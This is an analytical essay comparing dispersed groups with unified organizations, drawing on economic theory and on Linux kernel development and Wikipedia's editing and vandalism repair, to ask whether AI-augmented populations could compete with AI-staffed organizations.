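# Linux, Wikipedia and guerrilla movements: when dispersed groups match unified organizations, and whether they could match AI-staffed ones

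## Why unified organizations are expected to win, and what would count against it

A unified organization, such as a company, ministry or army, has one centre that can direct its members and their resources. A dispersed group consists of many actors who pursue a common result without a centre that can command them. Social scientists have good reasons to expect the unified organization to win at most large tasks, but a few cases seem to contradict this expectation. Linux, an operating system whose code anyone may copy and change, competes with the products of the largest software companies. Volunteers write Wikipedia. Guerrilla movements have outlasted armies with far more men and money.

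AI has made it a practical question whether dispersed groups can match unified organizations. In an AI-staffed organization, AI systems do most of the work and the management under one owner or leadership. An augmented population is many separate people who each use AI to extend their own abilities. If AI abilities spread widely, power may stay spread too, or the single organization may still win because its parts work together better than a population's do.

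Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, gives reasons both for and against expecting AI to concentrate power. Strong commercial competition would give consumers smarter and smarter models, which could narrow the differences between people, and developers who lag behind might catch up with the leader. On the other hand, large undertakings have so far needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders of such undertakings must convince all these people that the work is at least acceptable, which they would not have to do with an AI workforce. Part of Hadshar's worry is that a few people will have better AI than everyone else. Equal access would address that part, but it would leave open whether dispersed groups could coordinate well enough to compete.

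### What a centre can do

A unified organization can need fewer communication links than a dispersed group. In a group of n people without a centre, each person may have to deal with n − 1 others. That makes n(n − 1)/2 links, since each link joins two people. If everybody deals with a separate centre instead, n links are enough.

| People | Links between all pairs | Links to a centre |
|---|---|---|
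| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1,000 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, put the decentralized figure at n(n − 1), which is twice as high because it in effect counts each direction separately. They add that contracts multiply as links do, and that a centre can enforce its contracts by shutting an offender out of the whole network, while an individual partner can withhold only what they own.

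This arithmetic overstates the centre's advantage, though, because few jobs require everyone to talk to everyone. If a hundred people split into ten teams of ten, and one member of each team keeps in touch with the other teams, they need 450 links inside the teams and 45 between them, a tenth of the 4,950 needed to connect every pair. Someone at the centre also has to read what comes in over all hundred links. And people can share a central place for messages without taking orders from anyone. For example, a hundred people who read and write on one public page also need only a hundred links.

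A centre can also make people contribute. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued against the common assumption that people who share an interest will act on it. Suppose a contribution costs the contributor c and brings the group a benefit b, which its n members share equally. A self-interested member contributes only if b/n is greater than c. For example, suppose an afternoon's work costs a member $50 and is worth $1,000 to the group. He does the work in a group of ten, where his share is $100, but leaves it to others in a group of a hundred, where his share is $10. If they all reason the same way, the group misses out on a net gain of $950. Enjoying a shared result without contributing to it is called free riding, and it happens even when all the members agree on the goal and how to reach it.

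A larger group is also less likely to contain a member, or a small clique, with enough at stake to produce the whole result themselves, and it is harder to organize. Olson concluded that very large groups will normally provide themselves with nothing unless someone coerces the members or rewards them separately for contributing. A company can reward its employees with wages, and a state can coerce its citizens through taxes and conscription.

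He identified most of the limits of his rule himself. A group whose members have very unequal stakes does better, because one member with a lot to gain may find it worthwhile to provide the shared benefit for everyone. Medium-sized groups, where the others notice if one member stops contributing, may or may not succeed. He also thought the theory was not particularly useful for charities and religious groups. Volunteers who enjoy the work or believe in the cause probably resemble those groups more than the labour unions and farm lobbies he had in mind.

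Coase (1937) asked in *The Nature of the Firm* why companies exist if prices can coordinate production with nobody in charge. He argued that using prices has costs, which economists call transaction costs. Buyers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces these contracts with one, under which the worker agrees, for pay and within limits, to follow directions. The saving matters most when nobody can foresee what the job will require, since the employer can secure the worker now and settle the details later. Any dispersed group that has to agree afresh on each piece of work faces a similar burden, even if no money changes hands.

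The employment contract also lets a central authority move resources. In a market, workers move when relative prices change, but in Coase's firm a workman goes from department Y to department X "because he is ordered to do so". Similarly, a commander who sees a gap in the line can send the reserve into it, while a dispersed group can only announce the gap and rely on others to fill it. Against an opponent who reacts, this ability may well matter more than any saving on contracts. Human organizations can't fully rely on it, however, because employees resign and soldiers desert.

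Coase suggested three reasons why one giant firm does not do everything. As a firm grows, additional activities become more expensive to organize, its managers increasingly put people and equipment to the wrong uses, and some people want higher pay than they would accept from a small firm. A firm therefore expands until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as leaving that transaction to the market or to another firm. Inventions can shift this point either way. The telephone makes distant branches easier to run, which favours big firms, but Coase noted that firms will shrink if it cuts the cost of dealing in the market by more. Likewise, AI may not favour large firms even though it makes management cheaper, because it may reduce the cost of dealings between independent people even more.

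### Two replies: local knowledge and self-chosen work

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued against the central planning of whole economies. If a planner had all the relevant data, finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic, but no planner does, because the knowledge is scattered among separate people in often contradictory bits. Hayek allowed that a panel of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge. But much of the knowledge an economy depends on is about particular places, people and moments, such as which machine is idle, which surplus stock could bridge an interruption in supply, or which steamer is about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot convey this to a central planner, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on exactly those differences.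 Hayek concluded that the decision has to rest with the "man on the spot".

The man on the spot still needs to know something about everyone else, and Hayek argues that he learns it from prices. If a source of tin fails, the price rises, and users worldwide use less tin without knowing why. Hayek's essay is therefore mainly a defence of markets, and it fits volunteers awkwardly because they have no prices to go by. They need some other signal, such as a public list of faults to fix or articles to write.

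The essay is also a better argument against central decisions than against central ownership, because a company can let its branch managers decide and keep the power to overrule them. Delegating does create a principal-agent problem, the loss that arises when the people doing the work have different aims or information from those directing it. The conditions the essay describes may also be changing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that Walmart's headquarters can now learn from sales data what only the shopkeeper used to know about stocks and customers' tastes. They expect AI to capture more and more of such knowledge, including skills that people find hard to put into words, and they use a formal model to support the conclusion that control will then move toward the centre.

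Benkler (2002), in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, kept Coase's method of comparing costs but added another way to organize work, peer production, in which volunteers or independent contributors choose their own tasks and share the result, with little direction from prices or managers. An employer has to specify both the job and the person before matching them, and creative ability is hard to specify because it varies greatly between people and in the same person over time. Contributors have the best information about what they can do and what they feel like doing. Companies also tend to combine their own staff with their own materials, while an open project lets anyone try anything, which makes it more likely that somebody suited to a problem will come across it. People also misjudge themselves, so practically all successful projects of this kind have peer review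 or some statistical filter, according to Benkler.

He attached three conditions. The work must be modular, so that different people can make its parts independently and at different times. It needs fine granularity, which means the smallest useful contribution must be small enough for somebody with five spare minutes, though larger pieces for keener contributors also help. And integration, which means checking contributions and combining them into a whole, must take little effort. Otherwise, either the parts never come together or the person who assembles them has to claim the proceeds, after which the volunteers usually lose interest.

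Proofreading shows how much the size of each task matters. Volunteers for Project Gutenberg, which puts out-of-copyright books online, typically passed whole books or chapters to one another for checking. A separate site, Distributed Proofreaders, showed volunteers a single page of text next to a scan of the original, and by 2002 they were proofreading thousands of pages a month. But most attempts at collaborative novels read as disjointed, because a novel does not divide into small independent pieces.

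These conditions partly answer Olson's objection. Dividing the work into small tasks lowers c, which can keep b/n > c true even when a large membership makes b/n small. If a contribution takes five minutes and the contributor enjoys it, c is zero or less, and the size of the group no longer matters. This doesn't work when each person must put in years of dull or dangerous effort.

Benkler did not claim that peer production is always more efficient than firms or markets, and he left the question of when it is to later research. He also linked its rise to the conditions of the time, when computers had become cheap enough for individuals to own and human creativity was therefore the main input still in short supply. Neither condition would hold if AI systems supplied something like creativity in bulk, from hardware that only a few organizations could afford.

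### Many members, one controller

A project can draw on many dispersed contributors without fully dispersing control. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, large numbers of people complete small tasks for small payments, but whoever posts a task decides its content beforehand. Yelp's users choose which restaurants to review, but the company owns the platform and sets the terms. In *Peer Production and Cooperation*, a later handbook chapter, Benkler judges whether control is dispersed by who conceives the tasks and whether ownership brings the power to manage. In 2002, one of his prominent examples had been a NASA project in which tens of thousands of people mapped craters on Mars in five-minute sessions. In the later chapter he classifies it as crowdsourcing, where contributors carry out tasks that someone else has defined.

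Linux raises the same doubt, since Benkler acknowledged that integration in peer production is sometimes hierarchical and cited David McGowan's legal study, which found hierarchy in the development of the Linux kernel. Still, a centre that can only reject work has less power than one that can order it, and less again if people can leave with a copy of the product, as factory employees cannot. Editors of the travel guide Wikitravel came to dislike the policies of its corporate owner, Internet Brands. The licence on the text allowed copying, so they copied all of it and started Wikivoyage, an independent continuation of the kind programmers call a fork.

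### Four tests for a counterexample

Before Linux, Wikipedia or a victorious insurgency can count against the expectation that a centre wins, it has to face four questions.

1. Was control really dispersed? If a small core chose the tasks and nobody could leave with the result, the case is one of a unified organization that happened to run on volunteers. It may have beaten a unified organization that ran on employees, but that is a different finding.
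2. Did both sides attempt the same task? Two encyclopedias do. A guerrilla movement may only have to survive until the incumbent, the state or occupying power it fights, gives up, while the incumbent has to govern the country in the meantime.
3. How did their resources compare? Loose coordination gets credit it has not earned if the dispersed side simply had more people, or rich friends. Benkler's chapter recalls that IBM announced an investment of a billion dollars in its strategy for free and open-source software. In war the comparison has to include foreign sponsors, and how much each side will endure.
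4. How many similar groups failed?

Famous cases cannot answer the question about failures, because they are famous for having succeeded. Suppose that 10,000 dispersed groups and 100 unified organizations attempt comparable things, and that 1% of the groups and 50% of the organizations succeed. An observer who looks only at the winners sees 100 dispersed groups and 50 organizations, and concludes that dispersal works better, although a unified organization was fifty times as likely to succeed. These figures are invented to illustrate a real bias. The bias is worse for groups that never organized at all. Olson gave a section of his book to "forgotten groups", who have a common interest and suffer in silence, and such groups seldom leave a record. The count also has to include failed companies and defeated armies, or the same bias will favour unified organizations.

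One clear success by a dispersed group would refute the claim that unified organizations always win, but it would be almost no guide to how often such groups succeed. How much the success rate matters depends on the consequences of failure. At a success rate of 1%, three hundred independent attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success. One is enough for an encyclopedia, because everyone can then use it and the founders of the failed ones have lost only some spare time. People deciding whether to join an uprising cannot reason this way, because they may not survive a failed attempt.

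## Linux: separable code and a hierarchy of maintainers

Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, posted the first version of the Linux kernel on the internet in 1991. A kernel is the core of an operating system, which shares out the processor, memory and attached devices among running programs. By Command Linux's count, the first version had 10,239 lines of code, and early in 2025 the kernel passed 40 million. The number of developers has also grown, from 389 for version 2.6.11 to 1,150 for version 2.6.30 four years later, according to Linux Magazine's *Kernel Statistics*. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) reports a record 2,141 developers for version 6.19, released on 8 February 2026, including 333 first-time contributors.

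Linux took over markets in which companies used to sell their own operating systems. The *2017 Linux Kernel Development Report* (Corbet and Kroah-Hartman, 2017) claimed that Linux ran 90% of the public cloud workload by 2017 and dominated embedded devices and supercomputers. The report was published by the Linux Foundation, which promotes Linux, but few people would dispute the general picture. Android, which runs on most of the world's smartphones, also uses the Linux kernel. Solaris, which Sun Microsystems sold for servers, was one of the systems that lost out. Desktop computers are the big exception, since most of them still run Windows. Linux passes the test of having attempted the same task as its commercial rivals, at least on servers, where it beat them.

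### From an email to a release

Suppose an engineer at a laptop maker finds that a network adapter stops working when the machine wakes from sleep. She can download the whole kernel, correct the fault and test the fix without asking anyone. To get her correction into the official version, she writes a patch, a short file that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. Under the kernel's rules, each patch should contain one logical change and come with an explanation and a signed statement that she has the right to submit the code. A script lists the maintainers of the files she changed, and she emails the patch to them and to a public mailing list.

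Anyone on the list can comment. If a reviewer points out that her correction breaks an older adapter, she sends a revised version, and she may have to do so several times. Once the maintainer of that group of drivers is satisfied, he adds the patch to his own copy of the kernel, and from there it moves up to the maintainers of networking as a whole. On most working days a separate project, linux-next, combines the copies of all the subsystems, which shows early whether her change conflicts with someone else's. LWN (2026), a news site that covers Linux development, reported that well over 12,000 changes were waiting in linux-next when version 7.0 came out in April 2026.

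Torvalds is the last to merge changes. After each release he opens a merge window of about two weeks, during which the maintainers ask him to pull in what they have collected. The window for version 7.1 opened on 12 April 2026, and four days later he had taken 3,855 changes (Corbet, 2026, *The first half of the 7.1 merge window*). After the window closes, he accepts mostly fixes, issues a test version about once a week, and publishes the release when he thinks it is stable enough. Version 7.1 appeared on 14 June, nine weeks after 7.0.

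Linus Torvalds cannot closely read every change to Linux. Version 6.19 contained 14,344 changes and came out 70 days after the previous version, or about 205 changes a day. At five minutes each, reading them would take him 17 hours a day. He mostly has to decide which maintainers to trust, and they have to do the same with the people below them.

Contributions can be very small, as Benkler's conditions require. AIwire (2013) reported, from Linux Foundation figures, that about a third of the developers in any given release supplied a single patch. But integrating contributions takes a great deal of skilled work. Kernel developers spread that work over a hierarchy of people, and for many of them it is a large part of their job. LWN counted 19 developers who each reviewed at least one patch every day during work on version 6.9 in 2024, including five who reviewed more than two a day. A few months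 later, LWN noted that the lists of busy reviewers and testers barely change from one release to the next.

### Measuring how separable the code is

This hierarchy would break down if fixing a network driver regularly caused faults in the file systems, because every maintainer would then have to check everyone else's work. Researchers can measure how far the effects of a change could spread. They use a program to find every function call, an instruction in one source file that runs code in another. If file A calls a function in file B, A depends on B, so a change to B may affect A and any file that depends on A.

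To count the indirect effects, let M be a table with one row and one column for each of the N files, with a 1 in row i and column j if file i calls file j and a 0 otherwise. M² then shows which files are connected in two steps, M³ in three, and so on. The visibility matrix is the sum of M and these higher powers, plus a 1 for each file's effect on itself, with any entry above zero counted as one. The propagation cost is the share of the matrix's N² cells that contain a one, which is the average share of all files that a change to one file can reach.

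Take four files in a chain, where A calls B, B calls C and C calls D. A change to D can affect all four files, a change to C three of them, a change to B two, and a change to A only A itself. That fills 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 of 16 cells, a propagation cost of 62.5%. If a programmer rewrites B so that it no longer calls C, two separate pairs remain, which fill 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells, or 37.5%. Cutting one of the three direct links has removed four of the ten ways in which a change could matter. (Four completely separate files would still score 25%, because each counts as reaching itself, but in a program with thousands of files this hardly affects the result.)

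MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, used this measure to compare versions of Linux and Mozilla with similar numbers of source files. Mozilla is the web browser that Netscape developed as a commercial product and opened to outside programmers in 1998. Its first open version had a propagation cost of about 17%, against about 6% for Linux. Mozilla's developers then redesigned it to make it more modular, and by the end of the year its propagation cost was below 3%, lower than Linux's. A company's code can therefore become very separable within months if its developers aim for this.

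One pair of programs can't show much about open and commercial development in general. So in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* (2012), MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak matched open projects with products of the same kind written by small, closely knit teams, usually inside a company.

| Product | Open project | Closely knit team |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Linux, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% |
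| Operating system, similar size | Linux, 7.2% | Apple's XNU, 24.8% |
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% |
| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% |

In the comparison with Solaris, the average change could reach about 480 of the 6,675 files in Linux and about 2,700 of the 12,081 in Solaris. Solaris's larger size does not explain the gap, because the propagation cost usually stays level or falls as a program grows. The number of direct links does not explain it either. Linux and XNU had about the same density of these links, but those in XNU formed longer chains.

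These percentages rest on limited evidence. The researchers compared only five kinds of product, all the open projects were large and successful, and programs were matched by type and size without checking that they did the same things. Open projects also often start after a type of product has matured, so their designers may have learned from older products. Some earlier studies had criticized Linux itself for the number of dependencies between its critical parts.

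It is also unclear why dispersed groups and separable code go together. People who have never met can't easily talk through a problem in person, so they may build fewer connections between their parts of the code. Or the founders of open projects may keep the parts separate on purpose, since newcomers could not otherwise understand enough to help. MacCormack and colleagues think both probably happen, and that selection also plays a role, because programmers can choose among many early designs and join the projects that are easiest to work on. If selection is the main cause, dispersed groups join projects that are already separable more than they make code separable themselves.

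The spreadsheet Gnumeric fits all three explanations. It had the highest propagation cost of the open products, and its development was hardly dispersed. One person made almost 40% of the changes, and four people made about 70%. In the Apache web server, whose propagation cost was below 1%, the busiest contributor made less than 7% of the changes.

Modularity is close to necessary for Linux to survive. Companies can also divide up their code, as Mozilla shows, but they often have less reason to, because they may care more about speed and their programmers can talk to one another.

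### Modules and free riding

In Olson's formula, a member's share of the benefit, b/n, shrinks as the group grows. Software does not have this part of the problem because copying does not use it up. The engineer with the faulty adapter gets the full value of her correction whether ten people or ten million also use it, though she may still prefer to wait for somebody else to write it.

In *The Architecture of Participation*, Baldwin and Clark (2006) used game theory to study when programmers would free ride, meaning wait for others to write code instead of writing it themselves. The developers in their model want a program for their own use and can copy whatever the others write. They concluded that people have more reason to join and stay if the code has more modules or more option value (the value of being able to try alternatives and keep the best). They also found that such code reduces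 free riding in equilibrium, the state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

An example with invented figures shows the effect of modules. Ann and Ben each need a program that is worth $100 to them and takes $60 of effort to write. If the program is one indivisible block and Ann writes it, Ben gets the full $100 benefit without doing any work, so he has no reason to spend $60 of effort writing it again. If the program is instead divided into two modules, each is worth $50 to each of them and takes $30 of effort to write. Once Ann writes the first, Ben can stop there with $50, or he can write the second and end up with $100 − $30 = $70. He writes it, and Ann, who reasons the same way, also ends up with $70. Neither needs to be generous or make an agreement, because each still lacks a module that is worth more to them than the effort of writing it.

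Dividing the code into modules spreads the effort more fairly, but Ann and Ben still gain $140 between them. A third user would benefit from both modules without contributing. If each module cost $60, neither would get written, although each would be worth $100 to Ann and Ben together. The model can explain why many people work on code with many useful parts, but under it, a part that benefits everyone slightly is unlikely to get written if no one benefits enough to write it. Modules might even encourage some people to wait, since they make it easier for others to do the work.

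Option value matters because programmers often don't know whether an idea will work. Suppose an attempt at a faster memory manager costs $20 and has an even chance of producing something worth $100 to each user, or nothing. The first attempt has an expected value of $50 to the person who makes it. If somebody else tries independently before the first result is known, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 1/2 to 3/4. This adds $25 of expected value for each user, including the second programmer, so the second attempt is still worth the $20. A third would add only $12.50, so nobody makes it. Two people therefore work on the problem, when one would have been enough if the result were predictable. If the code is modular, users can also combine the best version of each part instead of having to choose between whole programs.

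If the engineer shares a patch she wrote for her own use, she has to explain it and answer reviewers. She would rather receive other people's patches than go to this trouble. Baldwin and Clark treat sharing as a second game, a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the developers do better if everyone shares but each is tempted not to. Easier communication, rewards and repeated dealings can all encourage sharing. Companies that use Linux have a further motive to share, because they must adapt any patch they keep private to each new release, every nine or ten weeks.

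An early draft of the paper also concluded that, if development costs are equal, a company competing against shared code can expect lower profits the more modules and option value that code has. Mik quotes this conclusion in *Mik's Review*, in reading notes from the University of British Columbia. One weakness, according to the notes, is that the model adds up the values of modules as if they were independent, although a driver is worth little without the kernel around it. Another is that the model does not explain who writes the first minimal version. Mik's own objection was that many contributors are salaried staff who contribute for their employers' reasons.

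### Leaving, forking and sabotage

A project usually loses little when a programmer stops contributing, because her code stays in place and somebody else can take it over. A project can even survive the loss of its founder. The company AbiSource started the word processor AbiWord in 1998 and ceased operations a year later, but volunteers continued the work, and by version 0.9.1 the list of contributors had grown to 160.

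People who disagree with the leadership can also take a copy and leave. *Design Rules Volume 2* (Baldwin, 2022) uses "radical transparency" for the rule that nobody can stop others from viewing, copying, changing or redistributing the software. The Linux kernel's licence also requires anyone who distributes an altered version to make its source code available on the same terms. A project started from a copy, called a fork, can beat a large company's version. Sun turned its office software, StarOffice, into an open project called OpenOffice. After Oracle bought Sun, many developers distrusted the new owner and started LibreOffice from a copy in 2010. Oracle gave up its own version the following year.

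Forking the kernel would be much harder. Dissenters could copy its 40 million lines in minutes, but without enough maintainers of their own they would soon fall behind a project that takes in some 14,000 changes per release. A threat to fork is therefore credible only from a group large enough to maintain the whole kernel, such as several big companies acting together. An individual who is unhappy with Torvalds can keep a private version, but would have to adapt it indefinitely as the main kernel changes.

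A contributor who stays and sabotages the work is far more dangerous than one who withholds it, as the case of xz Utils showed in 2024. xz Utils is a small set of data-compression programs that is separate from the kernel but came with nearly every version of Linux. One unpaid maintainer had looked after it for years. A newcomer using the name Jia Tan sent useful contributions for about two years. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same operation, complained that the maintainer was too slow and urged him to share the work. He gave the newcomer authority to publish releases. Two releases in early 2024 contained hidden code that could have given its author access to a great many servers.

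Andres Freund, a programmer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should, and he traced the delay to xz Utils. He published his finding in March 2024, while the altered code was still mostly confined to experimental versions of Linux. Because the code was open, he could investigate a program that had nothing to do with his job or his employer. But nobody had assigned him or anyone else to check it, and a less curious person might have ignored the delay.

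Modularity limits the damage from most mistakes, but it tends to create a few parts that everything else relies on. In the finance program GnuCash, MacCormack and colleagues found one block of files that much of the rest of the program called. xz Utils had a similar role in a whole operating system, and it depended on one tired volunteer. Someone who betrays a project from such a position can do as much harm as someone in a company's most sensitive department, and volunteers are screened less. Companies are vulnerable too. In 2020 attackers who had broken into SolarWinds, a commercial software firm, hid malicious code in an update that went out to as many as 18,000 customers.

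### Who pays and who decides

Benkler wrote in 2002 that free software programmers did not generally take part because a boss had told them to, though some did. This no longer describes the kernel well, and may never have. By 2013, about 80% of contributions came from paid developers, according to AIwire. LWN's count for version 7.0, in 2026, identified 225 employers. The table combines LWN's figures with those in the Linux Foundation's *The Top 10 Developers and Companies Contributing to the Linux Kernel*.

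| Share of changes | 2015–16 | 6.9 (2024) | 6.10 (2024) | 7.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | 7.7% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| Employer unknown | 6.8% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| Intel, the largest employer | 12.9% | 12.9% | 15.3% | 10.8% |

The share of changes made by known volunteers has fallen, to as low as 2.4% in version 6.15 in 2025, but some of the people whose employer is unknown are probably volunteers too. If all of them were, the unpaid share would have risen slightly, from 14.5% in 2015–16 to 15.9% in 2026. Even then, about five in six changes would have come from people paid to make them. These figures count changes of every size equally, so they don't measure how much effort each group put in.

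Linux therefore succeeded with the support of Intel, Google, Red Hat and many other companies, not by beating rich companies with unpaid labour. Most of these companies make their money from something else, such as chips or cloud services, and want a good operating system to go with it. Olson's exception for unequal stakes fits them well. Intel gains so much from having its processors work properly with Linux that it will write the code for them even if no one else contributes.

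Although companies pay kernel developers, no single company controls the work. Intel can tell its own programmers what to write, but not Google's, and no employer's staff write anything near a majority of the changes. Individual authorship is even more dispersed. By LWN's count, the developer with the most changes in version 6.15 made only 1.8% of them. Torvalds cannot reassign developers the way the firm in Coase's example can order a worker from department Y to department X. If a dull part of the kernel needs work and no company wants to pay for it, he can only ask someone to do it.

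Torvalds can refuse code, however, and the power to refuse it is much more concentrated than the work of writing it. In version 6.15, about one patch in eight passed through maintainers who worked for Meta, although Meta's employees had written only about 3% of the changes in the two releases of 2024. The busiest contributor to 6.15 was Kent Overstreet, who wrote bcachefs, a system for organizing files on a disk. After repeated disputes about when Overstreet could submit new features, Torvalds stopped accepting his changes later in 2025, and bcachefs then disappeared from the official kernel. Overstreet was still free to work on it and kept distributing it as a separate add-on, but he had lost the easiest way to reach his users.

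Linux has a mixed result on the first test, whether control was really dispersed. Many separate employers and individuals decide what to write, while a small hierarchy decides which code is accepted. Linux is an alliance of unified organizations with a common gatekeeper, who depends on them because he can't make them contribute and they could, with great effort, replace him. It is still evidence against the view that a large and complicated product needs a single organization in command, but it is weak evidence about what a crowd of individuals could do without companies behind them.

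### How many open projects fail

Schweik and English (2012), in *Internet Success*, studied more than 170,000 open-source projects on SourceForge, then the best-known site for hosting them. Of the projects they could classify as successful or abandoned, nearly half had stopped before a first release, many more had stopped soon afterwards, and only about one in six had succeeded. Success meant roughly a few releases over at least six months of software that people found useful, a modest standard that a single programmer could meet.

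Large dispersed projects that succeed must be much rarer. When MacCormack and colleagues looked for open projects to compare with commercial products, they found that many had only one or two developers. Only a small number met their requirements of at least 300 source files and evidence of wide use. Companies seldom publish the code of products they cancel, so there is no matching figure for them, and we can't conclude from these numbers that open projects fail more often.

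Most of these failed projects took up only people's spare time, and the code may remain available for anyone to reuse. The low success rate matters more to a group that needs its own project to work.

Most of the projects that did grow large did not begin as dispersed efforts. Torvalds wrote the first version of Linux himself. One programmer started GnuCash, another started Gnumeric, two founders began MySQL, and AbiWord came from a company. In each case, a person or a small team first produced something that outsiders could try and improve. Baldwin and Clark's model does not explain this step.

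## Wikipedia: cheap contributions, cheap repair and an AI-written rival

Employers pay for most of the work on the Linux kernel, but hardly anyone pays Wikipedia's editors, who choose what to work on and write in their spare time. Wikipedia is therefore better evidence of what a crowd can do without corporate backing. The Wikimedia Foundation, a charity with several hundred employees, runs the servers, owns the name and collects donations. It does not commission articles and seldom intervenes in their content.

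Wikipedia's early competitors were unified organizations. Encyclopaedia Britannica had about a hundred full-time editors, who commissioned articles from thousands of outside experts. Microsoft, one of the richest companies in the world, sold an encyclopedia called Encarta but closed it in 2009. Britannica ended its printed edition in 2012, after 244 years. Free web search would probably have hurt both anyway, but most of their readers now use Wikipedia instead.

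### Nupedia and its replacement

Wikipedia's founders first tried to organize volunteers in the traditional way. In 2000 Jimmy Wales, who ran the web company Bomis, hired the philosopher Larry Sanger to edit a free online encyclopedia, Nupedia. Sanger wanted its editors to be experts, nearly all with doctorates, and every article had to pass seven stages. An editor assigned the topic and found a lead reviewer, who reviewed the draft before a wider group did. Two rounds of copyediting followed, and then final approval. Nupedia approved about 20 articles in its first year and had about 25 when it closed in 2003.

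Wales and Sanger opened Wikipedia in January 2001 as a place to collect drafts for Nupedia. Wikipedia ran on a wiki, a website whose pages any visitor can change. By the end of the year, volunteers had written about 20,000 articles. Both projects had the same founders, covered the same subjects and paid their authors nothing, so most of the difference in output probably arose because Wikipedia didn't require approval before publication. The article count exaggerates the difference, because many early Wikipedia articles were a few sentences long, while Nupedia's were finished essays.

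In Benkler's terms, the smallest useful contribution to Nupedia was a large part of a scholarly article, which then took months to get through review, while on Wikipedia it could be a single comma. But contributions to Wikipedia still had to be checked later, and nobody was assigned to do it.

### How accurate the articles are

In December 2005 the journal Nature compared the accuracy of science articles on the Wikipedia and Britannica websites. Its reporters sent pairs of articles to experts without telling them which encyclopedia each came from, and got 42 usable reviews back. The experts found eight serious errors, such as misunderstandings of important concepts, four in each encyclopedia. They also found 162 smaller factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per article against three.

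Britannica demanded a retraction in March 2006. It complained that Nature had sent reviewers only parts of some articles, had joined pieces of different articles, and had taken some texts from Britannica's yearbook and its encyclopedia for students. It also disputed many of the alleged errors, which Nature had not checked independently. Britannica thought the journal had also played down its own finding that Wikipedia had a third more errors.

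Nature refused to retract. It replied that it had compared what visitors to the two websites would find, and that reviewers who did not know the source would make the same mistakes about both. Blind review answers the complaint about careless reviewers, but it answers the complaint about excerpts less well, because someone who sees half an article will report omissions that the whole article doesn't have. The comparison supports the claim that Wikipedia's science articles were not far behind Britannica's, but not the claim that they were equal.

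Kräenbring and colleagues (2014) later compared Wikipedia's information on 100 drugs that medical students learn about with two pharmacology textbooks. They found that 99.7% of it was accurate, but that Wikipedia contained only 83.8% of what the textbooks did, and 68% of their material on how the body absorbs and clears a drug. Volunteers had left larger gaps where the material was technical and, presumably, less fun to write about.

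Articles on politics are harder to judge. Greenstein and Zhu (2018) compared nearly 4,000 pairs of Wikipedia and Britannica articles on US politics by counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress typically use. Wikipedia's articles leaned further toward the Democrats, but the difference was smaller for articles with many revisions.

### Why repair works

Wikipedia comes close to Britannica even though anybody can write nonsense on it, in large part because undoing a bad edit usually takes less effort than making it. Somebody might spend a minute replacing an article with insults, but Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of every page, so an editor can restore the old text with a click or two. Editors can also watch a list of the latest changes, or set the software to alert them when anyone alters a page they care about.

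A simple formula shows how much the speed of repair matters. If λ bad edits arrive per day and each survives for W days on average, the number of damaged pages standing at any moment is, on average,

L = λ × W.

If 100 bad edits arrive a day and each lasts five of the day's 1,440 minutes, the average number standing at once is L = 100 × 5/1,440, or about 0.35. Most of the time, a visitor could search the whole encyclopedia and find no damage. If each edit lasts a day instead, L rises to 100. These figures are invented, but the formula holds for any steady flow. Halving the repair time reduces L as much as halving the number of vandals, and Wikipedia can speed up repairs without keeping anyone out.

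Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave (2004) measured how long one kind of vandalism lasted, the deletion of most of a page. Editors repaired half of these deletions within 2.8 minutes, but the average deletion lasted 7.7 days because a few went unnoticed for a very long time. The formula uses the average, so 100 such deletions a day would leave about 770 damaged pages standing at any time. The often-repeated claim that Wikipedia corrects vandalism within minutes is therefore true of typical vandalism, but it is a poor guide to how much damage is present.

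Damage on a page that nobody reads does little harm, though, and readers of popular pages help find the damage there. Priedhorsky and colleagues (2007) combined Wikipedia's edit history with estimates of each page's views. They found that editors undid 42% of the damage almost immediately, before it was likely to mislead anyone, but that readers still saw damaged pages hundreds of millions of times.

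Plausible lies survive much longer on Wikipedia than insults. In May 2005 someone edited the biography of John Seigenthaler, an American journalist, to say that he had once been suspected of involvement in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. Seigenthaler had worked for Robert Kennedy and was a pallbearer at his funeral. The text stayed up for more than four months. Anyone can spot obscenities, but readers had to know something about Seigenthaler to recognize this claim as false.

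Software now does much of the routine repair. ClueBot NG, a program that volunteers have run since late 2010, scores each new edit by comparing it with examples that people have labelled as vandalism or honest work, and undoes the edit if the score is high enough. Its developers estimate that a threshold that wrongly undoes at most one honest edit in a thousand would catch about 40% of vandalism, and that allowing one in four hundred would raise this to about 55%.

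Wikipedia had come to depend on ClueBot NG, a program that a few volunteers looked after. In the first half of 2011 it stopped working four times, for days or weeks. Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these breakdowns as a natural experiment and found that bad edits took nearly twice as long to undo while the program was down. By the formula, about twice as much damage would have been standing. But human editors, some of them using other software, eventually undid the bad edits that the program would have caught.

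A defector on Wikipedia can therefore usually do little damage. An ordinary vandal harms one page for a short time, while the newcomer who betrayed xz Utils could have opened a great many servers to attack.

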